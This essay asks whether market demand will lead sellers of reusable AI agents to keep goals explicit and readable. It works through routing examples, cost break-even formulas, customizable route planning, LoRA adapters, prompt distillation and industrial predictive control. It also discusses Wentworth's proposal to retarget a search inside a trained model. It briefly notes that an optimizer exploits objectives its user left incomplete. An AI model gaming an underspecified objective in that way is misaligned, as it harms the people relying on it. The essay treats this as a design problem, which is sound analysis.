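# Will commercial demand for reusable agents keep their goals explicit?

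## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions to bring about some result, and a company that sells one has to decide where its customers specify that result. One can combine points from several writers on AI safety into an argument that commercial demand will lead companies to decide this well, without a regulator requiring it. A developer with many customers wants a single agent that each customer can give a different goal. The goal should therefore stay readable and separate from the rest of the system.

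### One product, two customers

Suppose a company sells a routing agent for delivery vans to two buyers. One is an online grocer that pays a penalty for every late order and wants speed. The other delivers furniture, promises its customers a day but not a time, and wants to save fuel. Both buyers serve a town that can be reached by two roads. The motorway takes 50 minutes and 9 litres of diesel, and the old road takes 62 minutes and 6 litres.

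The company could build the agent to score every route with the formula cost = a × minutes + b × litres and pick the cheapest. Diesel costs 1.50 euros a litre, so b is 1.50 for both firms. The grocer values a minute at 1 euro, which makes the motorway cost 63.50 euros and the old road 71, so its vans take the motorway. The furniture mover values a minute at 20 cents, which makes the motorway cost 23.50 euros and the old road 21.40, so its vans take the old road. Both firms use the same program with different values of a.

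That formula is an *evaluated objective*, a stated function that the system computes and maximizes when it chooses an action (minimizing a cost is equivalent). The settings page is an *explicit goal interface*, a place in a deployed system where someone states the objective and can change it without retraining. An agent is *retargetable* if it can pursue a new objective without retraining, and *inspectable* if a person can learn what it will actually pursue by reading its stated goal. Anyone who reads the furniture mover's settings can work out why its vans avoid the motorway, and that they would return to it if diesel fell below 80 cents.

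The company has other ways to serve both buyers. It could train a neural network on many fleets' past routes, each labeled with the fleet's goal, and let the customer type "save fuel". The typed sentence is a *conditioning input*, a goal that a trained network receives as input and has learned to follow but does not necessarily maximize. The company could also use *weight tuning*, further training that changes a model's parameters, either by supervised examples or by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). If the tuned model serves one task or objective and no longer takes that objective as an input, it is an *amortized specialist*. A lighter form of tuning leaves the shared model unchanged and gives each customer an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that the company can swap in for each request.

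### Five premises

The case for expecting visible goals from the market runs as follows.

1. Customers' objectives differ from one another and change over time.
2. Swapping an objective costs less than retraining the agent.
3. Competition among sellers therefore favours retargetable agents.
4. An objective that someone can swap must be separate from the rest of the system.
5. People can inspect an objective that is separate.

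If the premises are true, the agents that win customers will have goals that people can read. Premises 1, 2 and 3 are economic, though the costs in premise 2 depend on how engineers build the agent. Premises 4 and 5 are technical, so sales data could not establish them.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If all delivery firms wanted speed and always would, the company could train one specialist for all of them. If retraining became as easy as editing a setting, it could sell each firm a tuned model. Even if goals were easy to swap, buyers might prefer a specialist because it finds better routes, and a seller without rivals might build whatever it liked. If a goal can be swappable while spread across a whole network's weights, the company could have a reusable agent whose goal nobody can read. Premise 5 can also fail while the others hold. The routing agent might score routes with a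 second neural network, trained on each customer's past ratings. An engineer could exchange that network in a minute, but anyone who opened it would find a few million numbers rather than a readable goal.

No single text seems to state this whole argument, so it is reconstructed here from writers who each argue for part of it, usually for their own reasons. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supplies the economic starting point. It treats future AI as a continuation of today's commercial products, whose values come from market forces, regulation and, to a limited degree, developers' own values.

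Seth Herd agrees with part of the premise about changing goals. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he predicts that the builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad human-level ability) will make following instructions its central goal rather than try to give it a fixed set of human values. What such a system pursues changes with every new order. Herd's argument is based on keeping control of the system, however, rather than on customer demand. People who can still give orders can correct their mistakes as the system grows more capable, and they don't have to solve ethics before launch. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he calls instruction-following the de facto target of current work. By then he was more confident that developers would try it but less confident that it would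 be easy.

*FAQ*, a long set of questions and answers by the pseudonymous writer porby, comes closest to making the full argument. Its subject is what porby calls goal agnosticism. A goal-agnostic system has no standing preferences about the outside world and acts on a goal only when its input supplies one. The main candidate is a language model that can continue any kind of text. porby gives about a 70% chance that people can draw strongly superhuman ability from such systems in a usable form and that industry will also drift toward them because they are more useful. This is a market argument for agents that customers steer at deployment. But porby also asks whether goal agnosticism means having an optimizer with a goal that users can swap at will, and answers no. porby therefore accepts the economic half of the market argument but not the kind of machine that the technical half assumes.

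Market arguments for safe AI can also work without anyone being able to tell what a particular model pursues. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) assumes only that the user's utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, lies approximately in the convex hull of the AI companies' utility functions, meaning that some weighted average of theirs comes close to it. If one routing vendor cared only about speed and another only about saving fuel, a customer who wanted a mixture of the two would meet this condition, although neither vendor shares the customer's aim. The assumption becomes easier to satisfy as more models with different goals become available.

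### Direct and amortized optimization

Whether a swappable objective must be separate depends on when the optimizing takes place. *Direct optimization* means searching at run time for the action that scores best on an objective. A classical chess program does this. From the position on the board it lays out the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth; it scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best of them. With x for the situation, a for an action and J for the objective, the program computes

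a* = the action a that maximizes J(x, a).

The program uses J in its calculation at every move. A programmer can make the program try to lose by reversing the sign of J. Without J, the program could list moves but could not rank them.

*Amortized optimization* does this work in training, so that at run time a learned function gives the answer in one pass. A chess network can learn from millions of positions, each paired with a good move. Training adjusts the network's weights θ until its output f_θ(x) matches the good moves as closely as possible on average. After that, playing a move means computing

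a = f_θ(x).

The second formula doesn't contain the objective, J, which was used only to determine which moves counted as good in the training data. To make this network lose on purpose, its owner would have to train it again on new examples, because the finished network has no input for specifying a different objective. The term comes from amortized inference in Bayesian statistics, where a large amount of computation during learning makes many later answers quick to compute. In accounting, amortizing means spreading out an up-front cost. Here, the computation used in training is spread over the answers the network gives. A seller who recovers development costs from many customers is amortizing only in the accounting sense.

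Reinforcement learning comes in both forms. A model-based agent plans by predicting the consequences of its options, while a model-free agent learns from reward which actions to take, or how to estimate their value, and acts on what it has learned. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge (2023) points out that a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad under another. He contrasts model-free agents with a fully factored design, in which a world model predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function ranks the predictions, and a planner chooses. Engineers can replace any of the three without changing the other two. The routing agent with the cost formula is built this way, so the premise about separation is true of it by construction.

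Developers nonetheless build unfactored agents because, according to Millidge, full planning at every step takes an enormous amount of computation. Building the planning into a trained policy saves most of that computation but makes the agent less flexible, which is a good trade for an agent with one task or a few similar ones. The goal can also shape how the network represents the world. When training uses only reward from end to end, as in the early deep Q-learning systems, the network keeps only the information that matters for that reward, and the rest can't be recovered. A routing network that learned from travel times alone might contain no information about which hills use more diesel. In that case, the furniture mover could not retarget it even with full access to its weights.

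The title of Millidge's post refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can in principle go with any goal. He distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that someone could build a capable system for any goal they chose, from orthogonality at run time, which means that one system can switch between goals while it operates. The market argument requires the run-time version. Millidge says this version takes extra resources, because the system must carry knowledge that is useless for its present goal in case a later goal needs it. He expects real systems to fall at many different points between complete separation and complete specialization. The best point for a seller depends on how many different goals customers have and how often those goals change.

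Many strong systems mix the two methods, which complicates the premise that goals are easy to swap. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, searches through moves at run time, but it uses trained networks to choose which moves to consider and to estimate who is winning. If someone gave the search a new objective, the networks would still be trained for the old one, so the system can be hard to redirect even when its objective is readable.

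### Three things a seller can make swappable

The routing company can offer its two customers a change of goal in three forms, and they differ in what the customer can read.

| What the customer swaps | In the routing agent | What a new objective takes | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated objective | The cost formula | An edit to the formula | How the system ranks routes |
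| Conditioning input | The sentence "save fuel" | A new sentence | What someone asked for |
| Set of weights | An adapter or a whole specialist | Loading a file, once somebody has trained it | The label on the file |

All three are retargetable, but sets of weights can only be switched between aims that already have an adapter. Switching from the grocer's adapter to the furniture mover's takes no new training, but a third customer with a new aim has to wait for a third adapter. Only the formula is plainly inspectable, because the program computes the formula shown on the settings page.

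Even so, someone reading the formula learns only how outcomes are ranked. They still have to work out which routes come top, and they can't tell whether the customer wrote down everything that mattered. If the furniture mover forgets to include tolls, the agent will send its vans over toll roads to save a litre of fuel. porby bases a commercial objection on this weakness, arguing that a strong optimizer exploits whatever its user left out, and that the user of an ordinary product notices the bad results long before anything dangerous happens. porby's counterexample is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, which could give sensible advice on a complicated social situation even though nobody could have written out the objective that such advice serves. Where goals are hard to state, customers may well have good commercial reasons to prefer a conditioning input to an evaluated objective, which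 counts against the market argument that they will demand readable objectives.

With a conditioning input, the network computes a = f_θ(x, g), where g is the stated goal. In the training data the words "save fuel" accompanied certain routes, and the network learned the association. It may have learned to save fuel, or, if most thrifty fleets in the data used old roads, it may have learned to prefer old roads. These lead to different routes in hilly districts, but the stated goal is "save fuel" in both cases. porby makes a related point that a user can prompt a general predictor to play superhuman chess without turning it into a system that maximizes chess wins, because the prompt specifies the kind of moves a strong player would make and the rest of what the model learned still applies. This can help with safety, but it also means that one has to test the agent's behaviour to find out how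 closely it follows the words, and some agents depart from them.

A prompt box still meets the definition of an explicit goal interface, since someone states an objective there and can change it at will. The objective is separate from the network in the sense that its text sits outside the weights, but the mechanism that turns the text into behavior is inside them. Adapters do not meet the definition, because the customer selects a file and nobody states an objective to the running system.

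The word "retargetable" thus has a broader meaning in the economic premises than in the technical ones. Varied customers and competing sellers give a developer reason to offer an easy way of switching goals, and any of the three ways would meet that need. The inference from switchable goals to readable ones works for evaluated objectives. The economic premises could all be correct, and every vendor could sell reusable agents, without any customer being able to read its agent's goal.

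### Retargeting a search inside a trained model

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, became interested in separable goals for reasons unrelated to sales. They commonly divide their problem into outer alignment, which is choosing the right target, and inner alignment, which is getting a trained system to pursue that target. Inner alignment is hard because training selects for behaviour, and more than one internal goal can produce the same behaviour. If a system kept its goal in a distinct place that people could find and write to, most of the inner alignment problem would go away.

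John Wentworth made a proposal of this kind in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that an advanced AI will form an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends. He also assumes that training will produce a general-purpose search process that accepts different goals. Researchers with good enough interpretability tools, meaning methods for reading what a network's internal activity represents, would then find the concept and the search process, and make the concept the search's goal.

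Wentworth claims that this method would eliminate the inner alignment problem but leave the outer alignment problem unchanged. He acknowledges that the target would probably have to be expressed in the system's internal vocabulary, and that researchers might need to reconnect the search to the target throughout training so that a partly developed search never ran for long on a wrong goal. He would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

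If developers built an explicit goal interface with an evaluated objective, researchers would have from the start the structure that Wentworth hopes to recover afterwards. His follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022), gives a reason to expect such a structure even if nobody designs it. It defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. A path-finding algorithm is a small example, since it accepts any start and any destination. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it first finds a route to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different endpoint. Wentworth argues that trained systems have a relatively high chance of containing "a reusable general-purpose search module which takes in an explicit objective", because breaking problems into subproblems is very useful and training strongly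 favours compact solutions. This argument is close to the premise about separation, but it relies on pressure from training rather than from customers.

In the discussion of Wentworth's proposal, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people care about will contain such a search. He considered it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. He also objected that the search would be inefficient, since a model limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the ability lies in whatever generated those plans, and redirecting the final choice would not change that part.

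Wentworth answers that heuristics, the rules of thumb that keep a search short, depend mostly on the environment and little on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps a driver toward any destination. This argument is persuasive for maps but much less so for chess. A strong chess engine judges positions by how promising they are for winning, and those judgments would be of little help to someone who wanted to keep as many pawns as possible. Shah eventually granted that training could plausibly produce a system that calls its own search repeatedly on subproblems, and that his point about efficiency does not clearly apply to such a system. He still expected trained systems to be closely fitted to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

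His objection also applies to goals that a developer installs on purpose. The routing company could, for example, let a network propose five routes and apply the customer's formula only to choose among them. The formula would be visible, the agent would compute it, and the furniture mover could edit it at any time. But if the network learned from grocers which routes to propose, all five may be fast ones, and the cheapest may still use more diesel than taking the old road, which the network didn't propose.

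## When a reusable agent is cheaper than a specialist

Even if swapping an objective costs less than retraining, as premise 2 requires, a reusable agent can still cost more to run than a specialist. It usually does more work for each answer. It may read a longer instruction, run a larger model, or search for a result that a specialist has already learned. The customer pays for this extra work on every question but pays for retraining only when something changes, so a specialist can be cheaper for a customer who asks the same kind of question a million times.

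### The break-even for one customer

Take one customer who sends Q queries a year. Each query costs c_g with the general agent and c_s with a specialist. Training and testing a specialist costs F, and the customer needs k trainings a year, one whenever its objective changes or the developer replaces the underlying model. Over the year the general agent costs Q·c_g and the specialist costs Q·c_s + kF, so the specialist is cheaper when

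Q(c_g − c_s) > kF.

Suppose a query costs 10 cents with the general agent and 2 cents with the specialist, and the customer needs four trainings a year at $20,000 each. Training then costs $80,000 a year and each query saves 8 cents, so the specialist is cheaper above 1,000,000 queries a year. If each training costs only $500, the threshold falls to 25,000 queries a year, or about 70 a day. Later sections give real figures for such savings from the coding tool Cursor and the video platform Kuaishou.

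Dividing both sides by k shows that, to break even, the specialist has to answer at least F/(c_g − c_s) queries between one training and the next. That is 250,000 queries with the expensive training and 6,250 with the cheap one.

The inequality assumes that both agents give equally good answers. If the specialist's answers are worth an extra cent each to the customer, that cent adds to the saving, and the first threshold drops to about 890,000 queries a year. The inequality also assumes a fixed price gap. If the general agent's price fell from 10 cents to 4, the gap would shrink to 2 cents and the threshold would rise to 4,000,000. A specialist that saves money this year may therefore stop doing so even if the customer's goals don't change.

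### Why more customers do not settle it

The number of customers doesn't appear in the inequality, although the market argument begins with a developer who has many. If a specialist is cheaper for one customer, it is cheaper for each of a thousand similar customers.

Customer numbers matter when the general agent has a development cost of its own, D, that its users have to cover. With N customers, the general agent costs D + N·Q·c_g a year and separate specialists cost N(Q·c_s + kF). The general agent is cheaper when

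D/N < kF − Q(c_g − c_s).

Suppose D is $10 million and the other numbers are the same as in the expensive-training example. At 500,000 queries per customer, the right-hand side is $40,000, so the general agent needs more than 250 customers. At 2,000,000 queries, the right-hand side is negative, and every additional customer adds to the general agent's disadvantage. Developers often make the specialists by tuning the general model, in which case they pay D either way and the term cancels out.

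Extra customers can even make a specialist the better choice. Twenty grocers who all want fast deliveries and send 50,000 queries each can share one speed specialist, and together they reach the 1,000,000-query threshold that none could reach alone. More customers help the reusable agent only if they bring new objectives.

The strongest support for reuse comes from k, the number of times the specialist has to be trained. A customer with 1,000,000 queries a year breaks even at four expensive trainings, so the general agent is much cheaper if the customer's priorities change every month. Frequent replacement of the base model has the same effect even when the customer's goal never changes, because somebody has to tune and test the specialist again on each new model.

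### A measured price of flexibility

Researchers have measured these quantities in route planning, where the competing methods produce equally good results because they all find exactly the lowest-cost route. Computer scientists treat a road network as a graph of junctions and links, with a cost function, called a metric, that assigns a cost to each link. The grocer's and the furniture mover's formulas from the earlier example are two metrics on the same roads.

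The textbook method, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, explores outward from the starting point, always taking the nearest unexplored junction next. It works with any metric and needs no preparation, but it is slow on a large map. Faster methods do some of the computation in advance. Contraction hierarchies remove junctions from the map one at a time and add shortcuts between their neighbours that preserve the shortest distances, so that a later query can skip most of the map. Hub labels store, for each junction, its distances to a chosen set of hubs. The distance between s and t is then the minimum of d(s, v) + d(v, t) over the hubs v that appear in both lists, which can be found without searching the map. In both methods, the stored distances are valid only for the metric used to compute them.

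Customizable Route Planning (CRP), an algorithm from Microsoft researchers, keeps a road network's topology separate from its metric for as long as possible. In the 2011 paper that introduced it, Delling, Goldberg and colleagues defined the topology as fixed properties, such as the length, category and speed limit of each segment, and the metric as the rule that turns those properties into a weight for the segment. The algorithm has three phases.

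1. Preprocessing uses only the topology. A program divides the map into cells, with borders where few roads cross, and groups small cells into larger ones.
2. Customization applies the metric. For each cell, the program works out the cheapest way from every border crossing to every other and stores the results as shortcuts.
3. A query searches the streets near the start and the destination and crosses the cells in between by shortcut.

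The first phase can take minutes or hours, but the operator repeats it only when there are new roads (Delling et al., *Customizable Route Planning in Road Networks (Extended Abstract)*, 2013). Switching from saving time to saving fuel requires only the second phase, which takes a second or less on a continental network.

*Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, a 2016 survey by Bast and colleagues, compared these methods on a map of Western Europe. The times below are for routes that minimize travel time, with no penalty for turns.

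| Method | Work for each new metric | Average query |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | None | 2.2 seconds |
| Customizable Route Planning | 0.37 seconds on 12 processor cores | 1,650 microseconds |
| Contraction hierarchies | About 5 minutes on one core | 110 microseconds |
| Hub labels | About 37 minutes on one core | 0.56 microseconds |

On this test, CRP's queries take 15 times as long as those of contraction hierarchies and almost 3,000 times as long as those of hub labels. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (2014) reports a separate measurement that supports the table's figures for ordinary contraction hierarchies, with 91 microseconds per query and 109 seconds of preparation per metric on 12 cores.

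The survey's numbers are enough to estimate roughly when each method breaks even in total processor time. If the operator has already run CRP's first phase, customizing takes about 4.4 core-seconds, and CRP uses less total time than Dijkstra's algorithm from about the third query on the same metric. Contraction hierarchies use less than CRP after roughly 190,000 queries, and hub labels use less than contraction hierarchies after more than 17 million. The right amount of advance work therefore depends on how many queries arrive before the metric changes, as in the formula for agents.

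The flexible method, CRP, also needs less memory. It uses 3.11 GiB for shared data and 0.07 GiB for each additional metric, while hub labels need 18.8 GiB for a single metric. At the extreme, a precomputed table with the answer for every pair of junctions would allow lookups in 0.06 microseconds but would fill more than a petabyte of memory.

More realistic conditions also shrink the specialist's lead. When the metric is distance rather than travel time, contraction hierarchies take 870 microseconds to find the length of a route and CRP takes 1,910. With turn costs and a compact representation of the map, contraction hierarchies take 2,270 microseconds and CRP takes 1,670, so CRP is faster even before anyone changes the metric. With a less compact representation, contraction hierarchies take only 200 microseconds, but they need 23 minutes of preparation on 12 cores and 3.14 GiB of memory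 for that one metric. A good part of the fifteenfold advantage in the table came from choosing the metric that suits contraction hierarchies best.

### Why Bing Maps chose the flexible engine

*Customizable Route Planning in Road Networks*, by Delling, Goldberg and colleagues, describes CRP as the core of the routing engine then in use at Bing Maps, Microsoft's map service. Bing Maps reported in a January 2012 post, *Bing Maps New Routing Engine*, that CRP had replaced a modified version of Dijkstra's algorithm and that the service was processing route requests twice as fast. A press release from INFORMS, an operations research society, titled *Microsoft develops flexible routing engine for Bing Maps*, also gives 2012 as the year Bing Maps began using CRP.

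Microsoft thus moved from one flexible method to another, faster one. Its researchers wanted an engine that could take in live traffic and personal preferences, and changing traffic means that even one user with one goal needs a new metric many times a day. A service may well receive 190,000 queries between two traffic updates, but if the updates come every few minutes, a method that needs five minutes of preparation is always working with old traffic data. The break-even formula ignores this delay, which can rule out a specialist that passes the break-even test. Flexible methods also spread beyond Microsoft. *Nearest-Neighbor Queries in Customizable Contraction Hierarchies and Applications* (2021) reports that companies use both CRP and a customizable version of contraction hierarchies.

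Newer work has narrowed the gap in query time. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (Farhan and Koehler, 2026) combines customizable shortcuts with hub-style labels. On its European network, customizable contraction hierarchies took 524 microseconds to return a full route, while a basic version of the new method took about 130. The new method uses more memory and takes somewhat longer to customize. On the US network, customizing for a new metric took 19.1 seconds with a memory-saving setting, compared with 12.4 seconds for customizable contraction hierarchies. One parameter sets how much the method stores in advance, from almost nothing beyond the shortcuts to a complete set of labels. Beren Millidge expected AI systems to fall at many points between full separation and full specialization, and a routing operator can choose such a point by changing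 this parameter.

Farhan and Koehler also tested patching a specialist instead of rebuilding it. On most of their networks, repairing the specialized method's stored labels took longer than customizing the flexible method once 400 to 1,000 road segments had changed. On the European network, the limit was around 2,000 segments, less than 0.005% of the total. Patching is therefore faster when a few roads close, but not when rush hour changes travel times on many roads.

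At the other extreme, an operator can prepare a flexible engine for more reuse than it gets. Farhan and Koehler point out that if every query has its own metric, customizing typically takes more computation than an ordinary search with no preparation. Bast and colleagues are more optimistic because graphics processors cut CRP's customization to 36 milliseconds, which they consider fast enough to set a personal cost function at query time. This addresses the delay, but an operator would still need the extra hardware for each personal query.

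Routing is an unusually favourable case in one respect, because even the specialized methods compute the exact optimum for a known metric. An operator who commits to a specialized method therefore still knows what the engine optimizes. Training a neural network on one objective does not guarantee that the operator will know this.

### Serving many specialists from one model

For language models, adapters have lowered the cost of running specialists. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model transforms its internal representation x by multiplying it with large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is a correction:

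x(W + AB) = xW + xAB.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 8, A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows, so together they hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training and storing the correction therefore costs a developer far less than training and storing a full copy of the model.

An operator can add AB into W once, which gives a tuned model that runs as fast as the original. But each customer then needs a separate copy of the whole model, and the copies quickly fill a graphics processor's memory. Alternatively, the operator can compute xW and xAB separately, as on the right-hand side of the equation. Requests from all customers can then share the large computation, xW, and differ only in the small one, xAB, so the model doesn't have to be copied for each customer.

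*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a server built on this idea. It keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory, loads onto the graphics processor only those that current requests need, and fetches the next ones while those requests are running. On one Nvidia A100 processor with a 7-billion-parameter model, the server handled 8.05 requests a second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, so having 400 times as many specialists reduced throughput by about 5%. The server that kept merged copies handled 2.04 requests a second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100.

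Throughput stayed nearly flat because the number of adapters in use at once depends on how many requests fit in a batch, and the other adapters stay in cheaper memory. These tests used artificial traffic. The researchers also replayed request patterns from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and found similar behaviour, but with only about 26 adapters. Merging still worked better for a single adapter, but worse for more than two.

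*LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public web application that served 25 tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to thousands of users from a single A100. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes a later system, CaraServe, that reduces delays by starting to process a request on the ordinary processor while the adapter is still loading onto the graphics processor. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews versions for small devices and for models compressed to lower numerical precision. It also notes that different users' separate corrections still don't fit into the single large matrix multiplication that makes the shared part efficient.

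Adapter serving cuts a cost that the simple break-even formula left out. A specialist with its own machine adds a yearly cost H for hardware that sits idle between requests, so the condition becomes Q(c_g − c_s) > kF + H. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that H is $18,000 and that four cheap trainings cost $2,000. With the same saving of 8 cents per query, the specialist needs 250,000 queries a year. If 25 customers share the machine, H falls to $720 each and the threshold to 34,000 queries each, so having many customers helps the seller of specialists.

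The 8-cent saving has to come from something other than the adapter, such as a smaller base model that tuning has made good enough or a shorter prompt. The adapter adds a small computation to each request, so a tuned model costs slightly more per token (a word or piece of a word) than the same model without it.

Switching between existing adapters is now almost as cheap as switching between stated goals, which weakens the commercial reason for stating goals. A new objective still costs F, and so does a new base model, because A and B correct one particular W. A written instruction can be used unchanged with the next model, although a careful customer would test it again. Adapters are therefore most attractive to customers whose goals are settled and whose seller keeps the same base model for a long time.

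### Resending the goal or training it in

Many agents receive their goal as a long prompt that opens with the same instructions on every call. The customer pays for the model to read those instructions each time, and a developer can reduce that cost in two ways.

A language model computes intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them whenever it writes another token. A provider can use prompt caching to keep these results for the opening instructions, so that later calls starting with the same text skip that work. Caching doesn't change the instructions, and anyone with access can still read and edit them. After an edit, the model has to process the changed text in full once before the provider can cache it again.

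Prompt distillation removes the instructions. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the standard technique, context distillation, in which one language model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the prompt c and a query x, and the student sees only x. Training adjusts the student's weights from θ to θ_c until

f_θ_c(x) ≈ f_θ(c, x),

so that the student behaves as if it had read the prompt. A single query teaches the student only how the prompt affects that query. To make an instruction apply generally, the developer needs many different queries, along with the answers that the model gives to them when it can see the prompt.

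Suppose the instructions are 5,000 tokens long and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens. The instructions then add half a cent to each call. Distilling them costs $500, and the customer revises them four times a year, so distillation costs $2,000 a year and saves money only above 400,000 calls a year. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for cached text, the instructions add only a twentieth of a cent per call, and distillation doesn't save money until 4,000,000 calls a year. An edit costs half a cent with caching and $500 with distillation. These prices are invented too, but the tenfold rise in the break-even point follows from the discount, which makes caching one of the stronger economic reasons for keeping a goal in writing.

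Even when a prompt is cached, its stored results take up memory, and the model consults them for every word it writes. In the memory system that Sheng and colleagues designed, a prompt takes one page per token in each of its stored tables, and an adapter takes one page per unit of rank. A prompt of 5,000 tokens thus fills 5,000 pages in each table, while an adapter of rank 8 fills 8. On a crowded machine, that difference could make distillation worthwhile well before token prices do.

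Training is also getting cheaper. When the budget for updating a model is small, the learned method in *Doc-to-LoRA* outperforms ordinary context distillation and needs much less time and memory per update. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) lowers the cost of training new facts into a model, using a teacher that sees each question together with its correct answer. Cheaper training of facts suggests that training in goals will get cheaper too, but doesn't establish it, because a fact has one right answer, while an instruction such as "save fuel" has to shape decisions that nobody listed in advance.

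A third method falls between caching and distillation. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) trains one artificial token, a list of numbers that corresponds to no word, to stand in for a long prompt. The training teaches the model to reconstruct the original text from the token and to act as it would with the full prompt. The paper reports that the model keeps the original's role, style and task constraints while using much less computation. An operator could swap such tokens as easily as prompts, but a person couldn't read one and would have to rely on the stored original or the model's reconstruction of it.

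With full distillation, the developer can keep the original prompt as a record of the goal of the training. But editing it doesn't change the running agent, so the prompt no longer serves as an explicit goal interface.

A developer can also apply the break-even to each line of a prompt. The furniture mover's instructions might include "save fuel", which has stood for three years, and "the river bridge is closed until Friday". The bridge notice will expire before training it in could pay for itself. "Save fuel" is the better candidate for distillation because every call repeats it and nobody edits it. A company that cut costs this way would train the lasting aim into the weights and keep the temporary details in the prompt, so someone reading the prompt would no longer see that the agent is meant to save fuel.

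## Industrial controllers and planners sold with a stated objective

Oil refineries and chemical plants were buying controllers with a stated objective long before Bing Maps changed its routing engine. These controllers use model predictive control (MPC), which predicts from a model of the plant how temperatures, pressures and flows will respond to changes in the valves, then makes the change that scores best on a cost function. A vendor sells the same optimizing software to many plants, and each plant enters its own targets, limits and weights. MPC is therefore probably the oldest market test of the argument for explicit goals.

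### One control step

In a refinery, an MPC controller repeats the same four operations about once a minute.

1. It reads the instruments and corrects its predictions by the size of its latest error.
2. It predicts how the plant would respond to different sequences of adjustments over a fixed period ahead, called the horizon.
3. It finds the sequence that has the lowest cost and stays within the limits.
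4. It makes only the first adjustment, and then starts again with new measurements.

This is direct optimization, since the search happens at run time. The cost is usually quadratic, meaning that it adds up squared amounts. In a simple version with one measured output and one valve, it is

J = Σ q(y_j − r)² + Σ s(Δu_j)².

Here y_j is the predicted output at step j, r is the target value (the setpoint) and Δu_j is the valve adjustment at step j. The weight q sets the penalty for missing the setpoint, and s sets the penalty for moving the valve. Commercial versions add penalties for breaking soft limits and for leaving the preferred valve positions.

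Suppose a furnace is at 180 °C and its setpoint is 190 °C. Opening the fuel valve by one percentage point raises the temperature by 2 degrees within a minute. With a horizon of one minute, a move Δu costs q(10 − 2Δu)² + s(Δu)², which is lowest at

Δu = 20q/(4q + s).

If both weights are 1, the controller opens the valve by 4 points and the furnace reaches 188 °C a minute later. If an engineer raises s to 16, the controller opens the valve by only 1 point and the furnace reaches 182 °C. The first controller gets within a degree of the setpoint in two minutes, while the second takes eleven. The slower response may suit a plant that needs to avoid thermal stress. If the valve can move by at most 3 points a minute, the first controller opens it by only 3 and the furnace reaches 186 °C.

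### Thousands of plants

Qin and Badgwell (2003) collected figures from eight vendors in 1999 for *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*. The vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, about twice as many as four years earlier. Refining made up 67% of the applications they classified by industry, followed by petrochemicals and chemicals. The counts are rough because each vendor decided what an application was. One vendor might count a controller for an entire chemical plant as one application, and another might do the same for an engine controller that had sold thousands of copies. The figures also leave out systems that operating companies built for themselves. Badgwell had joined Aspen Technology, the vendor with the most applications, by the time the survey appeared.

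Those numbers are old, but the pattern across industries seems to have lasted. In *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*, Badgwell and Qin again name refining and chemical plants as the places where the technology has gained the most acceptance.

Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, an older method from the early 1960s, spread widely in fields such as aerospace but had little effect on the process industries. It also minimizes a weighted sum of squares, but engineers solve the problem once, in advance, and the finished controller multiplies its estimate of the plant's state by a fixed table of numbers. Qin and Badgwell list several reasons for its limited effect, including its lack of constraints, the differing performance criteria of individual plants, and errors in the models. They suspect that culture mattered most, because many plant engineers had never encountered LQG or thought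 it impractical.

### Why plants solve the problem online

The early history of MPC is a better guide to why the optimization stayed at run time. In the early 1970s, engineers at Shell Oil developed a version called dynamic matrix control. It had no limits built in, so the best adjustment was always a fixed weighted sum of the predicted errors, whose weights they could work out in advance. For the furnace with q = s = 1, the controller would only have to multiply the gap by 0.4, so a gap of 10 degrees would produce a move of 4 points.

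Limits made this shortcut harder to use. When a valve was about to reach its limit, Shell's modified controller had to add an equation and redo part of the calculation while the plant was running. In 1983 Shell engineers described a successor that moved from mostly precomputed control toward direct optimization. It put all the limits into a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem, and solved it at every step.

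The limits were worth this trouble because a plant often makes the most money right next to them. If a product spoils above 200 °C and the temperature swings by 8 degrees, the operator has to aim for 192 °C. A controller that keeps the swings to 2 degrees lets the operator aim for 198 °C. Qin and Badgwell describe this as the basic economic motive for MPC. One early refinery application brought in $150,000 a year by increasing the flow of a light product, and two columns at a PVC plant saved $220,000 a year in energy. A controller that acts every minute makes 525,600 decisions a year. At a tenth of a cent each, computing them would cost about $526, so a precomputed controller could save very little.

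Equipment failures are another reason to solve the problem online. Sensors fail, valves jam and operators take over parts of the plant, so the set of things to control can change from minute to minute. The largest system in the survey, at an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. Each input can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which gives 3^283 combinations (about 10^135) for a single step, too many for an engineer to prepare an answer for each.

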